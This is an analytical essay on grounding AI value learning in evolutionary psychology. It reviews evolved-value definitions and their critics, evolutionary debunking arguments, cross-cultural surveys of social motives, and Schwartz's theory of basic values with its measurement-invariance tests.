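The post's most persistent critic in the comments argued that human values conflict and that evolutionary psychology gives no reason to expect otherwise, so even a perfect catalogue of evolved values would be "a problem not a solution". Dearnaley replied that the definition covers only what the great majority of people share because they have the same genetic adaptations. It does not cover values on which people disagree, which is part of why the ordering is partial.

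This makes the definition more consistent, but it may leave little in it. Dearnaley wondered what to do if 2–4% of people carried different genes for some value, and the critic answered that politics looks more like an even split on questions that people cannot settle separately. A shared adaptation can also cause conflict. If everyone wants to outrank their neighbours, they all have the same value, but no outcome can satisfy all of them. The critic added that a value should at least help someone make a decision, and that an ordering that does not cover rights and cohesion does not help a legislator.

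The critic also listed ambition, hierarchy and a will to power among evolved human values, and warned that copying human values into an AI would not make it safe. Dearnaley agreed, because the proposal asks a system to serve human values, not to have them. A person may say that nobody should kill a human, "especially in my own case", and a system that serves people would keep the principle without claiming the same protection for itself. But the system still has to decide what to do for a user who wants to humiliate a rival. The wish to dominate is as plausibly an adaptation as the sense of fairness that restrains it. Dearnaley would presumably answer that the evolved compromises take priority, but the definition still includes the wish to dominate.

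The critic also expected evolved values to favour one's own tribe, since concern for all humanity is "a late and strange development". Dearnaley agreed that this was true on the savannah, but argued that it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances, where the assumption that a tribe is small has become maladaptive. The critic replied that technologically advanced tribes are fighting each other now.

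Dearnaley's reply here depends on what would be adaptive today, the same standard that did not settle what to do about sugar. It also shifts from what people value to what they would be wise to value. A learner that observed loyalty to a nation or a clan would have to treat that loyalty as an outdated assumption about group size, even if the people who held it had thought about it and stood by it.

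Dearnaley admits that the science is immature and that quite a lot of it could be described as "plausible just-so-hypotheses". Hypotheses about the evolution of social primates are much easier to invent than to test. Defining human values this way would require nearly solving evolutionary psychology, and perhaps neurology, psychology and economics as well, with AI systems doing most of the research. Dearnaley still thinks this is more tractable than solving ethics. Until then, a designer deciding whether a particular desire belongs in the reward function has to find out whether it is an adaptation, which a value learner can rarely determine from the behaviour it observes.

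### Whether an evolved origin discredits a value

Some philosophers argue that learning where a value came from can be a reason to give it up. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine what such arguments mean for AI. They compare learning a value's origin to discovering that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Proponents of evolutionary debunking similarly argue that our values lack justification because natural selection shaped them and does not track moral truth.

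Global versions of the argument challenge all moral values, including any that people might use to correct the others. Dale and Saad consider these versions the least plausible, since if an argument would overturn so much of what people believe, it may be the argument that they should reject. Local versions challenge particular values, such as revenge, self-interest or a preference for one's own species. They require some reason to think that evolution distorted these values but not others. For example, de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence. Without such a reason, an evolved origin counts equally against sympathy and revenge, so it doesn't help a learner choose between them.

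Debunking is also different from mismatch. A craving for sugar suits modern life badly, but it can't be debunked because it isn't a belief about what is right. An argument about origins could undermine the belief that strangers matter less than neighbours, even in someone who lives in a small village, where that belief may suit daily life well.

Dearnaley's definition describes what people value without saying that they are right, but this may not avoid the whole problem. Dale and Saad point out that people may want their values to respond to evidence, including evidence about where those values came from. Suppose a voter favours harsh prison sentences but would drop any view that she held only because revenge once deterred attackers. A system that serves her preferences has to judge whether the debunking argument about revenge is a good one.

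Dale and Saad do not think that inverse reinforcement learning can teach a system to do this reliably. Experts disagree about these arguments, so there is no agreed set of good examples to learn from. The system could also apply a lesson too widely. After learning to discard prejudice against other species because it stems from tribal tendencies, it might also stop treating friends and family as important. Dale and Saad therefore want systems to err toward changing their values too little, because a mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct one would not make a dangerous system safe. They suggest training systems to seek human approval before high-stakes actions, or giving power only to a group of AIs with differing outlooks that acts when most or all of them agree. They describe the standing of debunking arguments as "extremely controversial", but even an unsound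 argument can change what a system does.

### Executing adaptations without pursuing fitness

A simpler evolutionary definition would say that people want fitness itself, rather than listing their adaptations. The main theoretical objection is Tooby and Cosmides's distinction between executing adaptations and maximising fitness. An evolved mechanism keeps responding to its cue after the cue has stopped correlating with reproductive success, as taste buds that still favour cheeseburgers show. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) argue that the mind contains specialised circuits that respond to things according to their evolved significance, as well as general-purpose learning and reasoning, and they reject the view that it is mostly the latter.

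*Evolutionary Psychology*, an entry in LessWrong's collection of topics, gives the example of a man and a woman who meet in a bar. He likes her clear complexion, which would once have been a sign of fertility but now comes from make-up. She likes his confident manner, which once suggested that a man could provide for children. They go to a hotel and use a condom since neither wants a child, even though the preferences they are acting on evolved because they helped people reproduce.

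A reward function for fitness and a reward function for the cues would predict much the same behaviour in a world without make-up or condoms. Their predictions differ in modern societies, where many people who could afford large families have small ones. A defender of the fitness claim can reply that parents with fewer children can spend more on each, and that richer children might eventually leave more descendants. But for a couple with two children to have more descendants in the long run than a couple with four, each of the two children must leave, on average, more than twice as many descendants as each of the four.

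Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012, using records of about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. People with fewer children and higher social status had descendants who were more successful socially and economically. The advantage of a small family was greatest where status was already high. But neither small families nor high status led to more descendants in the long run, and the number of children people had strongly predicted how many descendants they had.

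The study covers one wealthy country and cannot show what any particular couple wanted, which may have been success for their children, status for themselves, or more sleep. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with people limiting their families to maximise fitness. A learner with fitness as its only feature would have to treat the small Swedish families as mistakes, and Boltzmann-rational choice does not predict so many mistakes in the same direction. Even a rough model in which people want their children to prosper would do better.

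### Many kinds of value

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller accepts that evolution shaped human values, but his conclusion is nearly the opposite of a reductive account's. He thinks that people have many distinct types of value, and that alignment researchers lose important information when they combine them all into one utility function. Utility theory uses a number to represent both a taste for one flavour of jelly bean and a Muslim's taboo against pork. It also has trouble distinguishing people who avoid animal products for their health, for ethical reasons or because of an allergy, if they buy the same food.

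Inverse reinforcement learning commonly uses weighted sums, which can misrepresent taboos. If eating pork has a weight of −1,000 and each jelly bean has a weight of 1, the model predicts that 1,001 jelly beans would make up for breaking the taboo. A larger penalty only increases the number of jelly beans needed. A person for whom no number would be enough gives avoiding pork strict priority over jelly beans. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function can represent a strict priority between two goods that vary continuously. Real taboos are not always absolute. Jewish and Islamic law both let a starving person eat forbidden food, which places survival above the taboo but does not mean that jelly beans could ever outweigh it.

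Utility theory can often describe people's choices, at least after the fact, and Miller does not deny this. Miller's more useful argument is that knowing what kind of value each preference reflects would help a system predict preferences it has not been told about. Miller imagines a working mother who tells a new household system that she likes chocolate croissants, blue silk dresses, her baby being safe, promotions, criminal justice reform and going to Mass on Sundays. She might swap the croissant for another pastry, but probably would not trade away her baby's safety. The system might use her religion to predict what she eats in Lent, but it would learn very little from it about which films she likes. She may also be more candid about wanting an aisle seat than about her politics, because people have more reason to impress others with their political views.

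To the objection that a powerful enough algorithm could discover these types from a vast record of human behaviour, Miller replies that this may be possible in principle, but asks how anyone would check that it had found the right ones. That is a fair question, but it also applies to Miller's own list. Miller cites as evidence of variety thirty subfields of psychology that study different values, from food preferences to religion, but these divisions may reflect how universities organize the subject rather than how the mind is organized.

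### Heritability and shard theory

Miller has also used genetics to argue against shard theory, a simpler theory of where values come from that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. The theory holds that human values are "contextually activated heuristics", which experience builds from simple innate reward circuits, and that most of the brain's circuits begin more or less random and learn from scratch. Turner argued that genes could not wire in a fear of death directly, because each brain learns the concept of death for itself and stores it in a slightly different place.

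In *The heritability of human values* (Miller, 2022), Miller calls this a relatively "blank slate" theory and says that it conflicts with studies of twins and adopted children. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within some population, that goes along with genetic differences:

h² = V(genes) / V(trait)

A 2015 review of twin studies covering more than 17,000 traits found an average heritability of 0.49, and Miller estimates that of political values at about 0.4. Some traits also become more heritable as people grow up. Miller thinks shard theory predicts a decrease, because if genes only provide a few simple rewards at the start, experience should matter more over time.

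Byrnes, whose account of innate drives influenced shard theory, accepted the twin studies but disputed what they imply. People with similar innate rewards tend to end up with similar lives, but this takes time. A child whose rewards make her receptive to authoritarian politics won't support it until she has heard the arguments for it. By adulthood she probably has, so the influence of her genes becomes more visible. Byrnes also pointed out that a person may like thousands of particular things, such as a certain river or neighbour, without having a separate gene for each. Pope said he already expected genes to account for about half the variation in a typical trait. He explained that shard theory concerns how genes influence values and does not predict a particular level of heritability.

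Miller replied that evolution has plainly equipped animals to avoid death, however their brains are wired. Jumping spiders, for example, have extra eyes that detect predators behind them. Turner agreed, but said that such adaptations do not require a circuit that fires only when someone thinks about death. By then they were mostly answering different questions, Miller's about what a trait is for and Turner's about how genes could build it. A value learner can represent a fear of death without answering either question, but Turner's matters for predicting which other fears a person could have learned.

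Heritability is a weak basis for Miller's argument. On another copy of *The heritability of human values*, a commenter who agreed that values are largely genetic objected that heritability could not support Miller's claims. Miller asked what measure would be better, and the commenter could not offer one. Heritability describes differences between people, not the values themselves. If a religious revival made everyone in a country more devout by the same amount, everyone's values would change, but the variation and the heritability would stay the same. And if all people loved their children to the same degree, there would be no variation for genes to explain, even if the love were entirely innate.

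Heritability could still improve a learner's prior about an individual. Miller suggests that a system could start from the known values of someone's parents and siblings, or eventually from their genome. But a heritability of 0.4 for political values could reflect one inherited drive behind all of them or dozens of separate ones. Miller's remarks support both possibilities. The essays stress how many types of value there are, while a reply in the shard theory discussion says that most of the fundamental values worth aligning AI with are common to most mammals. To count people's values, researchers need to know which ones vary independently, so that someone can be high in one and low in another.

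## A survey of seven evolved social motives in 42 countries

Psychologists who study fundamental social motives score each person separately on seven motives, so someone can score high on care for relatives and low on concern for status. They chose the seven by asking which social problems human ancestors had to solve repeatedly. *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) reports scores from 15,915 people in 42 countries. A designer could use the seven motives as the features of a reward function and the scores as a first guess at the weights.

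| Motive | Recurring problem for human ancestors |
|---|---|
| Self-protection | Homicide and assault were many times more common than in modern societies |
| Disease avoidance | Infections killed many infants and adults |
| Affiliation | People could not get enough food without allies who shared the risk |
| Status | Respected people probably had better access to resources and mates |
| Mate acquisition | Every ancestor had to attract at least one mate |
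| Mate retention | Helpless children benefited greatly from the care of two parents |
| Kin care | Relatives depended on one another for food and protection |

The framework's moderate evolutionary claim is that people pursue these goals directly and need not know what the goals did for their ancestors.

### From Maslow's pyramid to seven motives

The list grew out of a revision of Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. In 1943 Maslow proposed that people have physiological needs and needs for safety, affection, esteem and self-actualisation (fulfilling one's creative potential). Most psychologists then thought people had a few basic drives, such as hunger and thirst, and learned their other wants from these. On that view, a child learns to want its mother because she provides milk. But Harry Harlow, Maslow's graduate adviser, found that rhesus monkeys raised in isolation preferred a soft dummy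 mother to a wire one, even when only the wire one fed them.

*Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues, 2010) kept Maslow's idea of several independent motives and supported it with later evidence from other animals. Rats, which search for food in the dark, learn to avoid the taste of a meal that was followed by sickness, while quail, which search by sight, learn to avoid its look. Each species learns in a way that suits how it finds food. Kenrick and colleagues argue that human motives are specialised too. They split Maslow's need for affection into friendship, romantic love and family care, because people apply different rules to each. Parents expect to give a child far more than they get back, but the same imbalance can end a friendship. A value learner with a single feature for affection would have difficulty predicting both.

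Kenrick and colleagues also thought that Maslow had failed to distinguish what a motive evolved for, when in life it appears, and what triggers it at a given moment. For instance, Maslow put sexual desire at the bottom of the pyramid beside hunger, although it appears many years later. They moved it, and put finding a mate, keeping a mate and parenting at the top. Their layers overlap because early motives remain active throughout life and take priority again when circumstances require it. A successful artist may ignore meals while working, but will think about food when starving.

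### The removal of self-actualisation

Kenrick and colleagues removed self-actualisation from the pyramid. They considered whether it might be a by-product of other abilities, such as imagining the person one could become. They leaned toward the view that creative work brings status and mates, as it did for Pablo Picasso and Duke Ellington, and so has no evolutionary function of its own. They argue that a pursuit can matter a great deal to someone without being a distinct evolved motive. They do not claim that everyone who masters an instrument or a mathematical proof consciously wants status.

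This account may be right about evolution and still mislead a value learner. Suppose a woman plays the cello alone every evening and turns down invitations to perform. She wants the music, even if musical skill evolved because it won admirers. A learner with only the seven motives as features would probably attribute her practice to a desire for status and her refusals to error, and it might keep suggesting competitions.

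Two commentaries raised related objections. In *What Happened to Self-Actualization?* (2010), Peterson and Park called the revision overdue but thought it premature to reduce self-actualisation to status and reproduction. In *A Theory of Human Needs Should Be Human-Centered, Not Animal-Centered* (2010), Kesebir, Graham and Oishi objected to the whole approach. They agreed that a theory of needs should be evolutionary but said this one bypassed the human uniqueness Maslow had wanted to capture. In their view, culture shapes motivation over the history of the species, over a person's lifetime and from moment to moment. They thought studying how genes and culture evolved together would be more promising than a "mammalcentric" theory.

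Kenrick and his three collaborators on the revision replied in *Pyramid Power* (Schaller, Neuberg and colleagues, 2010), which sets two conditions for a fundamental need. The need must have had a clear link to reproductive fitness through a substantial part of human evolution, and there must be a strong case that it matters to everyone everywhere. They argued that self-actualisation meets neither condition and may appeal mainly to people in modern, individualistic Western societies. They left out the wish for meaning because it serves every motive in the pyramid, since people have to make sense of the world to satisfy any need. They agreed that culture can change the order of people's priorities, but not which motives are on the list.

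They also conceded that people may want other things, such as self-actualisation or everlasting happiness after death, much more than status or parenthood. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build a value learner on the pyramid, because a devout man may want salvation above everything else, and that goal does not meet the two conditions.

### Scores from China and elsewhere

Pick and colleagues used the Fundamental Social Motives Inventory, in which people rate 66 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The inventory measures the seven motives with 11 subscales of six statements each. Affiliation has three subscales, for enjoying groups, wanting independence and fearing exclusion, while mate retention and kin care have two each. Local teams gathered answers in 32 countries between 2016 and 2019, and in 29 countries between April and November 2020, during the pandemic.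 Nineteen countries took part both times.

In the first wave, Chinese respondents scored caring for family highest, at an average of 5.90, followed by staying with one's partner at 5.64. Self-protection averaged 5.15, status 5.08 and disease avoidance 4.54. Mate seeking, the inventory's name for mate acquisition, came last at 3.79, just below the middle of the scale. Family care also scored above mate seeking in the other 31 countries of that wave, but the gap ranged from 1.16 points in Japan to 3.29 in Pakistan. A learner that began with the world average would therefore start with these two motives in the right order almost anywhere, but its estimate of the gap between them would be wrong in many countries.

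Circumstances also mattered. Between the two waves, the average for disease avoidance rose from 4.05 to 5.13 in the United States and from 3.80 to 4.67 in the United Kingdom, but only from 4.54 to 4.57 in China. The two waves were separate samples, so some of the change may come from who answered. Still, a pandemic is likely to make people care more about infection, and a learner that fixed its weights in 2019 would have misjudged many people a year later.

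Pick and colleagues then grouped the countries by the similarity of their scores. In the first wave, the United States was grouped with several Latin American countries, and Italy and Spain with Senegal, Uganda, Thailand and China. South Korea was close to Canada in both waves. If these groupings are real, a designer who set a prior by region or wealth would often choose badly. The groupings may partly result from how participants were sampled, though, because the researchers used whichever students, local volunteers and paid online workers they could recruit. The researchers aimed for 200 people per country, but the Serbian sample had only 67.

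The survey cannot show that its list of motives is complete, because participants rated only the motives on it. No subscale measures concern for a stranger's welfare, for example. The affiliation statements concern friends and groups, and the kin care statements concern relatives, so a person's willingness to send money anonymously to a stranger would barely show in their scores.

### Family care above mate seeking

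The low scores for mate seeking surprised some of the people who had developed the framework. Ko, Pick and colleagues (2020), in *Family Matters*, compared the motives among 7,296 people in 27 societies. All 27 also appear in the first wave of the 42-country survey, so the two publications are not independent evidence. Ko and colleagues expressed the gaps between motives as effect sizes, which measure a difference in standard deviations. A simple version is:

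d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, and SD is the typical spread of the scores around them. In China, the average scores for family care and mate seeking differ by 2.11 points and the SD is about 1.15, so d is about 1.8. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 a large effect.

Ko and colleagues originally reported a difference of d = 1.54 between family care and mate seeking across the 27 societies. *Corrigendum* (Ko, Pick and colleagues, 2021) fixed coding errors in the data from Spain and raised the figure to 1.62, which did not change their conclusions. Men scored higher than women on mate seeking, but only by 0.24, much less than the difference between the two motives.

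Most people who have a partner are not looking for another, which may partly explain why mate seeking ranks below family care. When Ko and colleagues pooled their samples, single people scored much higher on mate seeking than people in relationships (d = 1.21). But even single people put family care well above mate seeking (d = 1.03), as did 497 American undergraduates with an average age of 19 (d = 1.52), a group psychologists might expect to be preoccupied with finding partners.

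The two motives also had opposite links to well-being among 263 American online workers. Those who scored higher on family care tended to be more satisfied with life (r = 0.22) and less depressed (r = −0.33), while those who scored higher on mate seeking tended to be less satisfied (r = −0.22) and more depressed (r = 0.31). A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in life satisfaction, and it does not show what causes what. Ko and colleagues suggest that people high in mate seeking may be lonely or having trouble finding a partner. If so, a system that discouraged a lonely man from looking for a partner because mate seeking is correlated with depression would make it harder for him to find the relationship he wants.

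People also ordered the motives differently when researchers asked a different question. In another study, 565 people described what they would be doing if they were pursuing meaning, pleasure or self-actualisation, then rated how far each answer reflected the framework's motives. For pleasure, they rated mate seeking as highly as family care. They rated status highest for self-actualisation, which fits the decision to treat self-actualisation as part of status. However, participants could rate only the motives the researchers gave them, so the cellist could have said that her playing had a little to do with status, but not that it was mostly about the music.

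### A sound list with the wrong weights

Ko and colleagues admit that their own publications and textbook gave far more space to sexual attraction than to family life. The rest of the field did the same. In a word cloud from an article on popular topics in evolutionary psychology, the largest word was "sex" and the next largest was "attractiveness". These researchers devoted most of their attention to a motive that people rate near the bottom, even though kin care was on their list of motives all along and inclusive fitness, which depends on helping relatives, is among the most basic ideas in their discipline.

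Some of the reasons are practical. Many researchers study undergraduates, who are at the age when finding a partner matters most, and researchers can measure one person's attraction to a photograph in a laboratory much more easily than they can study a family. Other reasons come from the theory. Nobody leaves descendants without first finding a mate, and theories of sexual selection make bold predictions about how people choose mates.

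Evolutionary theory can explain the opposite priority just as well. Ko and colleagues note that human children do not produce as much food as they eat until they are between about 15 and 22, whereas chimpanzees do so from as early as five. Finding a mate is therefore a short step in human reproduction, and parents, siblings and grandparents do most of the work of raising the child. This is a good explanation, but they offered it after seeing the scores. Because the theory fits either order, a designer has to get the weights from data about people.

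The inventory's averages are not ready-made weights either. Suppose a household assistant has to predict whether a young woman in China will spend Friday at her grandmother's birthday dinner or on a first date. Its designer uses the Chinese averages as weights, 5.90 for family and 3.79 for finding a partner, and treats each evening as fully satisfying one motive. With β = 1, the choice model gives:

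P(dinner) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2.11)) ≈ 0.89

If the researchers had used a scale from 0 to 100, the same opinions would have produced a gap of about 35 points, and the assistant would have been almost certain that she would go to the dinner, even though only the questionnaire's units had changed. The scores may suggest which motive usually matters more to her, but only her choices, or her answers about particular trade-offs, can show how much of one she would give up for the other.

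She might also go on the date because she sees her grandmother every Sunday and has not met anyone interesting for a year. Ko and colleagues describe finding a mate as a goal that people can "check off", while family bonds need attention for decades. The large difference between single and attached people suggests that the weight on mate seeking should depend on a person's situation. Kenrick and colleagues allowed for this with their overlapping layers, but a learner that assigns each motive one fixed weight cannot represent it.

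### Young respondents and unequal statements

The comparison between family care and mate seeking depends on how easy the statements are to agree with. One family statement reads "Caring for family members is important to me." One mate-seeking statement reads "I spend a lot of time thinking about ways to meet possible dating partners." Someone who hasn't phoned home for a month could still agree strongly with the family statement. In psychologists' terms, the family statement comes closer to measuring a value and the dating statement to measuring an active motive. The gap would probably shrink if the family statement were about spending a lot of time thinking of ways to help relatives.

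Ko and colleagues partly addressed this by asking 3,214 adults to rank short descriptions of ten goals, which removes the difference between importance and time. Mate seeking again came last by a wide margin. But the participants had an average age of 47 and an interest in life coaching, and the description of mate seeking was "Finding a new romantic/sexual partner", which few people in contented couples would rank highly.

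People may also exaggerate their devotion to family because it sounds good. Ko and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they note that the respondents were anonymous and that the pattern held in societies with very different attitudes to sex. In *What Motives Do People Most Want to Know About When Meeting Another Person?*, Billet, McCall and Schaller (2022) asked 1,502 North Americans to imagine meeting a stranger and to choose which of the stranger's motives they would most like to know about. Given no other details, people most wanted to know about kin care and mate retention. This supports the idea that family motives matter in everyday life, but it also gives a reason to doubt the self-reports. People took the motives they most wanted to know about as signs of trustworthiness and warmth, so anyone who wants to seem trustworthy has a reason to claim them.

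Ko and colleagues also point out that people can report what preoccupies them, such as status, more reliably than the evolutionary reason for it. A value learner needs to know only what preoccupies people, but people can be wrong about that too. Ko and colleagues recommend checking the results with measures of behaviour.

Respondents in the first wave averaged 24 years old. If anything, their youth should have raised scores for mate seeking, which makes the high scores for family care more convincing. It also meant that some countries' samples included very few parents. In the second wave, care for one's children averaged 1.00 in Singapore and 7.00 in Turkey, the lowest and highest possible scores, with no variation in either country. Each figure comes from at most ten parents, so a value-learning system that treated them as reliable would wrongly represent Singaporeans as indifferent to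 their children.

Comparisons between countries need more caution than comparisons between motives. Someone who tends to agree with every statement will score higher on both family care and mate seeking, so the gap between the two scores stays about the same. But if people in one country agree more readily than people in another, or understand a translated statement differently, the countries' averages will differ even if people's motives don't. Comparing countries therefore requires measurement invariance, which means that the questions measure the same thing in the same way in each country. Schwartz's surveys of values also depend on it.

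### From scores to behaviour

The inventory would be most useful to a value learner if its scores predicted what people do. Pick and colleagues cite experiments in which activating a motive changed behaviour. For example, thinking about finding a mate led men to take more risks and women to conform more. These experiments show that a motive can affect behaviour when something brings it to mind, but they do not show that a person's usual score predicts their usual behaviour.

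*Effects of fundamental social motives on environmental variation of compliance during pandemics* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared motive scores with compliance with pandemic rules among nearly 6,000 people in 31 cities, using a short Chinese version of the inventory. Compliance had a correlation of 0.31 with disease avoidance, 0.29 with care for family and 0.25 with mate retention. Disease avoidance accounts for about a tenth of the variation in compliance between people, which is respectable for a few questions about motives. Care for family had almost as strong a correlation, so a value-learning system that considered only the fear of infection would have missed people who followed the rules to protect their parents.

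These correlations are less specific than they look, because every motive in the inventory except independence predicted compliance. Some respondents may have given high ratings throughout. Liu and colleagues also measured compliance by asking how serious it was for other people to break the rules, for example by taking a lift without a mask, and a person can disapprove of rule-breaking in others and still break the rules.

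They also studied 22,588 users of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. They trained a model on the writing and inventory scores of 184 people, used it to estimate each user's motives, and measured compliance by how rarely the users posted phrases such as "no need to wash your hands". The correlation with compliance fell to 0.05 for disease avoidance and 0.02 for kin care. Estimating motives crudely from posts would make any real link look weaker, but the questionnaire may also have overstated the link by measuring motives and compliance together. Neither study recorded whether anyone wore a mask. Finding out how far people act on the motives they report requires observing their conduct, as experiments with lost wallets do.

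## Schwartz's circle of values in 49 cultural groups

Schwartz's theory of basic values includes the concern for strangers that the inventory of social motives leaves out, along with religious tradition, obedience to rules and independent thought. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) tested the theory on 53,472 people who answered in 32 languages. A designer could learn from their results whether people in different cultures distinguish the same values, and which values tend to go together.

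### From three requirements to nineteen values

Schwartz defines values as broad goals that apply across situations. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) traces all the values to three requirements of human survival: meeting biological needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups going. Because these requirements are universal, he expects people in every culture to recognise the values that serve them.

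This derivation is loose. Many other lists would fit the same three requirements, so the case for this one has to come from data.

Psychologists before Schwartz had mostly just listed values. Milton Rokeach, for example, had people rank two lists of 18 values. Schwartz started from Rokeach's survey, according to *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*. He added a theory of how values relate to each other. The table shows the ten values in the original 1992 theory and their later subdivisions.

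| Value | Goal | Later divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | None |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | None |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | None |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
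| Tradition | Keeping cultural, family or religious customs | None |
| Conformity | Not breaking rules or upsetting others | Rules; interpersonal |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Understanding and protection of all people and of nature | Tolerance; concern; nature |

The rows form a circle, so universalism is next to self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible, so a person can often serve both with one action, while values on opposite sides conflict. Defying a boss, for example, fits with self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. Schwartz groups the values into two oppositions: openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) versus conservation (security, tradition and conformity), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) versus self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism falls between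 openness to change and self-enhancement.

The values blend into each other like the colours on a colour wheel, so the theory does not fix how many there are. In 1992 Schwartz called the division into ten "arbitrary". In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the same circle into nineteen. They split six of the values and added two, face and humility. Face, the wish to protect one's public image, lies between power and security. Humility lies between conformity and the self-transcendence values.

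The finer divisions matter when they predict different things. Schwartz and colleagues describe a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who valued a stable society tended to see immigration as harmful, while valuing one's own safety did not predict this view. A learner that treats security as a single value might offer a stronger door lock to someone worried about social order.

Nineteen values do not cover everything. Schwartz and colleagues found no consistent place for health on the circle, because it lay far from the other security items in 45% of 255 earlier samples. They suggested that health is a further value whose meaning varies between cultures, but they left it off the list. That would make it hard to use these features to describe the man with early diabetes who tells his household system not to buy cake. The anonymous giver is easier to describe, because universalism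 covers care for the stranger, tradition covers religious duty and hedonism covers the pleasant feeling. However, guilt is missing because it is a motive and not a value.

### Comparing oneself with a portrait

Schwartz's first questionnaire asked people to rate abstract words such as "equality" as guiding principles. It worked less well with teenagers and people with little schooling, so he replaced the words with short portraits of people. One portrait for conformity reads "It is important to her never to annoy anyone." Respondents rate how much the person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The current version has 57 portraits, three for each of the nineteen values, and does not use the word "values".

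Some people give high ratings to nearly everything. Researchers often correct for this by centring, which means subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's scores:

c = x − x̄

Here x is the person's score on one value, and x̄ is their average over all the portraits. Suppose one woman scores 5 on conformity and averages 5 overall, while another scores 4 and averages 3. Their centred scores are 0 and +1. Relative to her other values, conformity is more important to the second woman, even though she rated it lower. Schwartz prefers relative scores because people usually trade values off against each other when they act.

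### The map of values

To test the circle, Schwartz and Cieciuch used multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of correlations into a map. They calculated how strongly each pair of the nineteen values correlated across people. A computer then placed the values as points on a flat surface, with strongly correlated values close together and negatively correlated ones far apart. The method does not favour any particular order of the values.

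When Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled the 49 groups, giving each equal weight, the values appeared around the circle in exactly the predicted order. The spacing was uneven, but the theory predicts only the order. The prediction was not completely independent of earlier data, because Schwartz and colleagues had studied maps from 344 earlier samples in 83 countries when they worked out the nineteen values. In about half of the earlier samples that had used portraits, though, benevolence and universalism had swapped places.

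Schwartz and Cieciuch then rotated each group's map to match the pooled map as closely as possible and measured how similar the two were along each axis. Their measure was Tucker's phi:

φ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ²)

xᵢ is value i's position on an axis of the group's map, and yᵢ is its position on the same axis of the pooled map. Phi is 1 if one set of positions equals the other multiplied by a positive constant. By convention, a phi above 0.90 counts as a match and one below 0.85 as a mismatch.

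One axis runs from values focused on other people to values focused on oneself, and all 49 groups matched the pooled map on this axis. The other runs from growth, such as creativity and tolerance, to self-protection, such as safety and obedience. On this second axis, 40 groups matched, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not. The remaining groups, including Turkey and South Korea, fell in between.

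The match on growth and protection was closer in countries that ranked higher on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy (r = 0.48). Schwartz and Cieciuch think that development gives people more freedom to pursue growth. The questionnaire may also work better for people who have more schooling or answer in their first language. The Ghanaian respondents answered in English, which is a second language for most people in Ghana. The choice of questionnaire affects the result. When Ronald Fischer compared 53 samples of teachers who had rated abstract words, the average match for the ten values was 0.53, against 0.95 with the new portraits.

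A learner should therefore be careful about assuming that growth and protection are opposed. A woman's love of new ideas is weaker evidence that safety matters little to her if she lives in Manila than if she lives in Zurich.

### Benevolence at the top and power at the bottom

In the typical group, people gave the highest ratings to caring for those close to them. The median centred score was 0.79 for caring, 0.73 for being dependable and 0.60 for freedom of action. Tradition scored −0.72, control of resources −1.33 and dominance over people −1.40. Schwartz and Anat Bardi had found a similar order in 62 countries with the older survey, which used abstract words, so the order probably doesn't depend on how the portraits are phrased.

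This fits the survey of social motives, in which people rated family care far above mate seeking. But that survey measures ambition with a single scale for status, while Schwartz separates achievement, control of resources, dominance and face. Achievement and face scored close to zero, more than a point above both control of resources and dominance. A learner with one feature for status could not represent someone who wants colleagues to respect her work but doesn't want to manage them.

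Centred scores would work badly as weights in a reward function. If the weight on control of resources were −1.33, the model would predict that the typical person turns down free money. A negative centred score means only that a value matters less to someone than their other values do on average. The learner would need a zero point that separates things people want a little from things they want to avoid, and centring removes it.

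### What researchers can compare across cultures

Comparing countries on these values also requires measurement invariance. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, give as a sample portrait "Obeying all the laws is important to her". A simple model of someone's answer to it is:

x = τ + λv + e

Here v is how much the person values following rules, λ is how strongly the answer responds to that value, τ is the baseline answer, and e is everything else that affects the answer. The baseline might be higher in a country where people are embarrassed to admit any disrespect for the law.

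Psychologists test for three levels of measurement invariance. Configural invariance means that the same portraits go with the same value in every group. Metric invariance means that λ is also the same, so a one-point difference in the value changes the answers equally in every group. Scalar invariance means that τ is the same too. Temperature scales show why scalar invariance matters. A degree Celsius and a kelvin are the same size, so researchers can use either to study whether people buy more ice cream as the temperature rises. But the scales have different zeros, so someone who compared 20 degrees Celsius with 290 kelvins by the numbers alone would wrongly conclude that the second temperature was higher.

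Schwartz and Cieciuch established configural and metric invariance for the values in three of the four broad groups of values: openness, conservation and self-transcendence. Scalar invariance failed for all four. For self-transcendence, a fit index on which 1 is perfect dropped only from 0.953 to 0.947 when they required the same loadings (λ) in every cultural group, but fell to 0.877 when they also required the same intercepts (τ). For openness, requiring the same loadings lowered the index by 0.011 in their rounded figures, which was the limit they had set.

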